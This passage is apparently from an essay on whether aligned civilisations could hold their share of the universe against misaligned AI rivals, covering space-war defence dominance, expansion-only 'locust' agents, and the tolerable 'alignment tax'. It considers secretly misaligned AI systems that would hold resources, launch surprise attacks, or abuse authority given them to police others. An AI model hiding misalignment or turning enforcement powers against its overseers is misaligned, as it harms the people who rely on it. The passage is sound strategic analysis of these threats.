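A commenter on Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* thought it about 80% likely that space conflict mostly favours defence, because an attacker has to send a great deal across space to dislodge someone who can defend with a small fraction of local resources. On that estimate, taking no precautions against rivals that want only to expand would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. This in effect treats every case where attack is easier as a total loss. However, the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, and defenders who had to do without them would give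 up much more to stay safe. The commenter also thought it about 40% likely that some agents could cause vacuum decay, which local defences would not stop.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered a war between two mature civilisations that each hold a galaxy. He concluded that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a defender and would probably lose more than it could gain. Wiblin explains the reasoning with an attack from Andromeda on the Milky Way. A laser gives no warning, but the attacker sees targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course. Missiles can steer as they approach, but at 90% of the speed of light they would give the defender up to 250,000 years' warning, and the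 defender could make them miss with a small push. An invasion fleet would be easy to see because it would have to slow down.

Some of the physics in Millidge's essay is doubtful. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an online review, lists nine objections, including an error of ten orders of magnitude in the optics, but says the main conclusion may still hold. Millidge made exceptions for attackers driven by ideology and for defenders who are young or unprepared.

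The second exception matters most here. The aligned and misaligned sides would start on the same planet, or at most a few light minutes apart, with most people and machines in known places. They would not have millions of light years of empty space to protect them. Even if mature galaxies are safe from each other, an aligned side 20 times larger could still lose to a surprise attack before settlement began.

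Defence also doesn't solve every problem between settled systems. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a single rogue star system could harm everyone else even if it couldn't conquer its neighbours, for example by setting off a race to grab whatever was still unclaimed. Nobody could police this from another galaxy, because the news would take millions of years to arrive. Enforcement would have to be local, so people would probably have to arrange it before their probes left. The side that stopped to do this would face another alignment tax just when delay is most dangerous.

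### Rivals that want only to expand

Carlsmith separates two problems that people often treat as one. Both sides in an arms race would rather have smaller arsenals, so both gain from an agreement they can trust. In Dai's example of two galaxies, a deal would likewise raise each player's payoff from 0.75 to 1. Better technology may make such agreements easier to keep.

Carlsmith's "locust-like" rival has nothing to gain from this kind of deal. If burning an entire galaxy would let it reach the next one 1% faster, an AI that wanted only to expand would gladly do it. An AI that wanted paperclips would object to the waste as much as people would, because it could have made paperclips from that galaxy.

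The two-galaxy game shows how much A could lose this way. If B burns all of its 0.5, A's best reply is to burn about 0.21. A then keeps 0.29 and wins 29% of the second galaxy, for a total of about 0.59 instead of 0.75. To hold B to an equal share, A would have to burn everything too, which would leave it with a total of only 0.5. So A does better to accept the smaller share of the new galaxy, and B moves on to the next one from a stronger position.

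It is unclear how likely such a rival is. Carlsmith admitted that it was a little like cheating to pick, from all possible values, exactly those that would beat his own. The hypothetical misaligned system wanted as much computing power as it could get, which sounds close to those values. But if it wanted to own the computers and keep them running, it would have a reason to avoid waste and could bargain.

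Carlsmith responds to the charge that this is far-fetched by arguing that competition could gradually push values in this direction. An agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may outcompete one that values it as a means, and the same may happen among its successors. Rivals could also have smaller advantages of the same sort. An AI that did not care whether its distant copies kept its values would not need the resources the aligned side would use to keep its settlers faithful over millions of years. An AI that did not stop to reflect could launch sooner, even if doing so was a mistake by its own standards.

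### The dangers of suppressing competition

If bargaining cannot fix the problem, people could try to prevent such rivals from arising or growing large, much as they might stop a misaligned minority early. Carlsmith says this might involve banning the creation of agents with these values and enforcing limits on space settlement, reproduction, technical progress or military power. He finds these measures frightening, and they remind him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

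People who support such controls tend to imagine the best version, but they might get a totalitarian one. Even a milder version could bring stagnation, incompetence and a single culture with nothing to correct its mistakes. The controls also might not work. Whoever ran them would have to anticipate conflicts inside and outside the system, and hold back bad competition at every level without stopping people from learning or changing their minds. A civilisation that had made itself less competitive might also meet aliens that hadn't, although Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for any to be within reach.

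The free-for-all might be less bleak than it sounds. Expanding across galaxies takes great intelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. Some cooperation might survive because it is useful. He is less hopeful about beauty, or about kindness to the weak. On balance, he thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least from rivals that only want to expand.

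AI systems would presumably do much of the policing, since people could not watch every probe and data centre. If some of those systems were secretly misaligned, people would have given their rival weapons and the authority to use them. Strong controls are therefore most dangerous while nobody can verify that the AI enforcing them is aligned, which may also be when people feel they need them most.

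### How large a lasting tax people could bear

If the side with more resources at the start of settlement gets most of the stars, the aligned side has to be ahead after the 44 doublings. It could bear a permanent tax of up to about 15% of its growth if it started with 99% of the resources, but only about 2.9% if it started with 70.6%. If the two sides started equal, it could bear no permanent tax unless the misaligned side was held back for part of the time.

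A tax below these limits would reduce the aligned side's share only slightly if three other things were true: settlers can hold what they reach, they reach it in a few long hops, and any remaining rivals would rather bargain than burn resources or threaten to destroy them. The rest of its share would then be secure for as long as the stars last.

Even a 1% tax could be fatal if the sides were nearly equal when a winner-takes-all race began, or if colonies competed through thousands of short hops with nobody to enforce any rules. If attackers could take settled systems using few resources, no lead would be safe, because each side could still outgrow the other by seizing its territory after all the empty territory was gone.

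People cannot answer most of these questions soon, because the answers depend on the physics of probes and weapons that nobody has built. They have more control over the size of their lead. If they appear to control 99% of all resources but secretly misaligned systems run 30% of that share, the largest lasting tax they could bear is about 2.7%. Finding and removing those systems before settlement began would raise that limit to at least 15%.
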